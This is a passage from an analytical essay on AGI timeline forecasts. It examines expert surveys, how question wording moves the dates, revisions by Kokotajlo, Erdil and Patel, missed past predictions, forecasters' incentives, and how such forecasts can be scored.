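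The study covers text for pre-training, where there was already an enormous supply to select from. It does not cover the harder case, where the supply is small. A computer can produce a million new mathematics problems overnight and check the answers, whereas it takes a year to find out whether a year-long project went well. A thousand agents could run a thousand such projects at once, but their developer would still wait a year for the first results. If the agents needed five rounds of practice, each building on the last, the training would take five years.

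Companies can shorten this with simulations, though a simulated customer is only as realistic as its designers' understanding of real ones. They can also train models on shorter jobs and hope the skill extends to longer ones, as it has in programming. Their own research is already an excellent source of data about long projects, because each experiment leaves a record of what somebody tried, why, and how it turned out. This makes AI research easier to automate than most professions, but it may not teach a model much about running a school.

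### How much time faster research would save

Suppose the missing abilities would take ten more years of research at the 2025 pace, as Karpathy guessed that October. The table shows how long they would take at faster paces. Its first three rows cover METR's range of estimates.

| Pace compared with 2025 | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 7.7 |
| 2 times | 5 |
| 3 times | 3.3 |
| 2 times at first, then doubling every year | 2.2 |

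If the speed-up METR measured lasted and applied to the missing abilities, it would cut a ten-year forecast to about five years, even without runaway acceleration. AGI in 2027 or 2028 would require something like the last row, or far fewer problems than Karpathy had in mind.

The figures in all four rows are based on the assumption that faster research speeds up everything. If four of the ten years were spent waiting for robots to wear out or for long projects to finish, doubling the pace of research would cut the total only to seven years, and no speedup could cut it below four.

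Automated research would speed up progress on some of the missing abilities much more than others. Sample efficiency is probably the best target, because a company can train two small models on the same text and see within hours which has learned more. Researchers can test continual learning on simulated jobs, then confirm the results on a few long real ones. Developing reliability in messy work requires real customers and suppliers, at least some of the time. Robots need physical practice, which is slow and expensive, so automated research would bring forward an AGI that only does desk work much more than one that also works with its hands.

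## How far forecasts and expert surveys can be trusted

The ten years of research in that last calculation came from one person's intuition. A survey averages many people's intuitions, which evens out individual quirks but not shared mistakes. AGI has not arrived by most definitions, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. We can still check whether a group's answers are consistent and how well its members predicted things that have since happened.

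### What the main surveys found

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the autumn 2023 round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, covers a later round, which researchers answered in December 2024 but which came out in September 2026. For that round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

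Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 her team found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but people with strong views on AGI may still have been more willing to answer.

Other surveys differ in their questions and respondents. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports on a survey from 2012 and 2013. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published answers to a question about methods, not dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results of a small poll by the news site Cybernews.

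| Source | Who answered, and when | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | AI experts, 2012–13 | Machines can do most human professions | Even chance around 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts | 2,778 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Same survey | Machines can take over every occupation | Even chance by 2116 |
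| AI Impacts | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task; every occupation | Even chance by 2042; by 2098 |
| AAAI | 475 people, published March 2025 | Scaling up current methods produces AGI | 76% think it unlikely or very unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms top professionals in every desk job | 80% before 2100; if so, even chance by 2050 |
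| Forecasting Research Institute | Its superforecasters, same dates | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, even chance by 2047 |
| Playtech (Cybernews poll) | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say it exists, 44% expect it within five years |
| Metaculus | Volunteers, late October 2026 | One system passes a list of tests | Median of November 2030 |

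Superforecasters are people with excellent records on earlier questions. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part in the Institute's survey.

In the Cybernews poll, 52% also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. These add up to 118%, so at least 18% gave both answers. The AAAI result alone is therefore not evidence about dates, since someone can doubt that current methods are enough and still expect a breakthrough soon.

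A single median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the Institute's panel, attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty.

### How wording moves dates

The largest gap in the table comes from a single survey. In 2023 the researchers surveyed expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Instead it was 69 years later, and in the next round it was still 56 years later. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio.

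The two questions went to different participants, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but both groups came from the same pool and should have given similar answers. In the definitions on the AI Impacts wiki, both questions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Some respondents may have missed this. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the occupation question as also requiring economic deployment. Respondents may also have thought of typical tasks when asked about "every task", but of the hardest job to automate when asked about "every occupation".

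AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which the chance of human-level AI will reach a given level, and others for the chance by a given year. Someone who names 2045 as the year for a 50% chance might well say 30% if asked for the chance by 2045, although a consistent person would give matching answers.

Analysts have to combine the survey answers into a group forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a curve to each person's pairs and then merges the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose one person is certain that AGI will come before 2040 and another that it will come after 2080. Their average curve stays at 50% for the forty years in between, so any of those years could be the group's median. With thousands of respondents the problem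 is smaller, but the choice of method still affects the date.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with wording. In 2025 it described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each one. It first reported the answers as probabilities, and corrected this after critics objected. A predicted share can be very different from a probability. For example, someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose one scenario and 77% another thinks the first has no chance of being the most popular choice.

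The Institute's 2026 post gives two definitions of AGI. The main one covers every desk occupation. The other, in a footnote, requires a system to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote sets a higher standard for each task, but a system could meet it while being unable to do some occupations at all.

### Dates that keep getting earlier

In AI Impacts' surveys, the median forecast for when machines could do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. In its review of expert forecasts, 80,000 Hours found that every group it examined had shortened its estimates in recent years, and that none seemed especially reliable.

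When researchers repeatedly move their dates earlier, it suggests that they reacted too slowly to what they already knew. A forecaster who expects new evidence to move their date earlier next year should move it now, and each year without AGI should push the date slightly later, all else being equal. The latest revision could have gone too far, though, so the current dates aren't necessarily still too late. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed have moved to roughly the dates in the 2040s that a different group, Müller and Bostrom's respondents, gave more than a decade earlier.

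AI Impacts surveyed new people each time, so some of the change may come from who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and farming a 9. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of them stayed within one point of their first answer. Their views changed much less than the headlines about AI during those months might suggest.

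### Kokotajlo's revisions

When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, they expected a superhuman programmer to arrive about a year and a half later than in the story, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. Many people who had become excited about the first reasoning models moved their forecasts later as 2025 went on.

Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder, meaning AI so useful for writing software that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it, was late 2029. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that most of the AI 2027 scenario's descriptions of 2025 had held up, but that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the rapid acceleration they had predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.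 By July 2026, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% of the prediction.

In the meantime Kokotajlo had begun to move his dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that his median for an Automated Coder was now mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* because they saw "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to estimate how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtract one, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5, and three doublings would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. Their dates became only slightly earlier.

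Less than three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI progress had sped up to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland a 50% chance by about 2030.

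A surprising measurement can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large in 90% of cases where it was real and 10% of cases where it was not. Someone who initially thought there was a 4% chance of a real speed-up this large should then raise that probability to 27%, and still think METR was probably mistaken. Lifland and colleagues instead decided that their model had been wrong, though they could not say exactly why. This makes sense if they had never fully trusted the model's 4% estimate, but then its other outputs deserve less trust too.

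They reran the model, kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. Such runs had been rare, so this result relies on a small and unusual subset of the model's runs. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but several share inputs, including Anthropic's own data and METR's estimate, so they don't independently confirm each other.

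Zvi agrees with the direction of these changes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but thinks many people should have made them months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said. Small differences between forecasters mean little. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, one forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself and said his views "aren't that stable on reflection."

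### Erdil's and Patel's revisions

Erdil has also moved his date earlier, but by the end of 2026 it was still much later than Kokotajlo's. In 2025 he thought AGI was about three decades away, and by November 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040. AGI and full automation may not be quite the same event, but the change is large.

Erdil still thinks there is too little evidence for runaway software progress, but on Patel's podcast he was much more optimistic about nearer milestones. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any computer game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. So his late date for full automation isn't based on a belief that progress has stalled.

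Patel (2025) changed his mind most visibly. In June 2025 he explained that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, including by tidying up automatic transcripts the way a person would. The experience lengthened his timelines. He concluded that large firms were slow to use AI because the models lacked basic abilities such as continual learning, not because managers were stodgy. That December he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

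Early in 2026, Patel would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November he expected it by 2030. He attributed the change to the speed of progress in mathematics, METR's report, and figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. At OpenAI, the researchers who used coding agents most had increased their daily use from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer. This shows that they found the agents worth using, but it measures an input to their research rather than the results.

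Patel changed his date without deciding that his earlier complaints were wrong. When a reader asked whether he used AI in a real job, he replied that he had been arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities. He now thinks AI can automate AI research without them. His hundred hours with transcripts are therefore still good evidence about office work, but his new date depends on the much less certain claim that automated research will supply the missing abilities.

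Kokotajlo, Lifland and Patel all cite METR's report. If METR overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, all three probably moved too far.

### What optimists and sceptics got wrong

Optimistic forecasts about AI have been wrong for decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within about five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, who, besides reading scans, talk to other doctors, choose which scans to take and are responsible for the diagnosis.

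AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions by September 2026, four of them as misses. Besides Hinton's, the misses were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one hit was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

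One correct prediction out of five is a poor score, but someone who was right half the time would still get at most one of five right about 20% of the time. The site also picks the most dramatic predictions, which are probably less careful than most. Amodei did better with a less dramatic one. In 2023 he told Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person even after an hour's conversation, which is a fair description of the chatbots of 2026.

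Sceptics and cautious experts have made the opposite mistake of underestimating AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad gold that AI won in July 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. One such result proves little, since events with a probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 times. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Models did both by 2026, unless mathematicians find a fault in all the main proofs.

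The Institute's experts were still cautious late in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but the forecast suggests that few panellists expected one within a year.

In spring 2026 the Institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey had even closed, METR reported a little over three hours for Mythos Preview. Experts also gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes

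log₂(8 / 1.5) ≈ 2.4 doublings

That is about 10 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 17 months if it doubles every seven. The median expert therefore expected progress to slow to well under the pace of even the older trend. The median member of the public, who said 2037, expected it to almost stop.

In these examples, optimists were mostly wrong about jobs, and sceptics about well-defined tests. Optimists assumed that a machine that could do the most impressive part of a job could soon do the rest, while sceptics doubted that it would do the impressive part as soon as it did. If this pattern continues, AI will meet test-based definitions of AGI earlier than experts expect, and definitions that require it to do whole jobs later than company heads expect. But these forecasts became famous because they were wrong, so they can't show how often either side is right.

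### Whether interests explain the dates

A company head who says AGI is near may attract investors and staff. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*, which suspected that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". The missed forecasts by Amodei, Musk and Altman were all too early, which fits this suspicion. But people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to start AI companies, so the misses could come from sincere overconfidence.

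People inside an AI company also see more of the technology. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Staff may gain financially if AI succeeds, but they also have more practice with it. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of other US adults said it cut the time a task took to a quarter or less. The study can't separate the effects of financial interest, experience and the choice to work at Anthropic.

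It is better to look for people whose forecasts go against their interests. Erdil works at Google DeepMind and gives a late date. The AI Futures Project has no model to sell and wants development to pause, though an alarming date also helps that cause. According to METR, Anthropic's public report in August understated how much its research had sped up. A higher figure would have brought the company closer to its own safety threshold, so company statements can be too low as well as too high. An unsupported date from a company head deserves heavy skepticism, much more than a measurement that outsiders have checked.

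Sceptics are often accused of moving the goalposts. Questions with fixed wording can test this, because nobody can change them after the event. Murphy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI help with a Millennium Prize problem "would be a major achievement in mathematics." Anyone who agreed then but now calls such a proof trivial has changed their standard. That doesn't apply to people who have always said that AGI must be able to learn a job, however many theorems models prove. Patel, for example, kept that standard even when he changed his forecast date for AGI.

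Optimists change their targets too. Kokotajlo's group made its April and August forecasts about an Automated Coder and focused its November update on a Superhuman AI Researcher. The change is reasonable because the second milestone matters more for self-improvement, but it makes the group's accuracy harder to track.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. At the end of 2027, someone who follows Agüera y Arcas could say that the prediction had come true four years early, while someone who uses the Forecasting Research Institute's definition could say that it had failed. Without a definition, nothing could clearly count against the prediction, so readers learn very little from it.

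A forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten is much better. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027. People could still argue about which jobs count, but they could also score the result. A common method is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.06 if AGI does not arrive and 0.56 if it does, but neither result would show whether 25% was the right number. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a useful forecaster has to average less than that over many questions.

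Some of the more careful forecasts are also hard to score. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so whether or not it does, they will have given that outcome at least a 35% chance. Their main milestone depends on what a company would prefer to do, and no company has to reveal that preference by dismissing its researchers. The forecast also assumes that AI companies will not deliberately slow down, so it will be neither right nor wrong if they do.

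Erdil's prediction about games is less important than any of these but much easier to check. By the end of 2027 anyone will be able to pick a game on Steam and see whether an AI can beat it. A forecaster who gets many such questions right deserves more trust about AGI, though success with one-year forecasts is only limited evidence of skill at fifteen-year ones.
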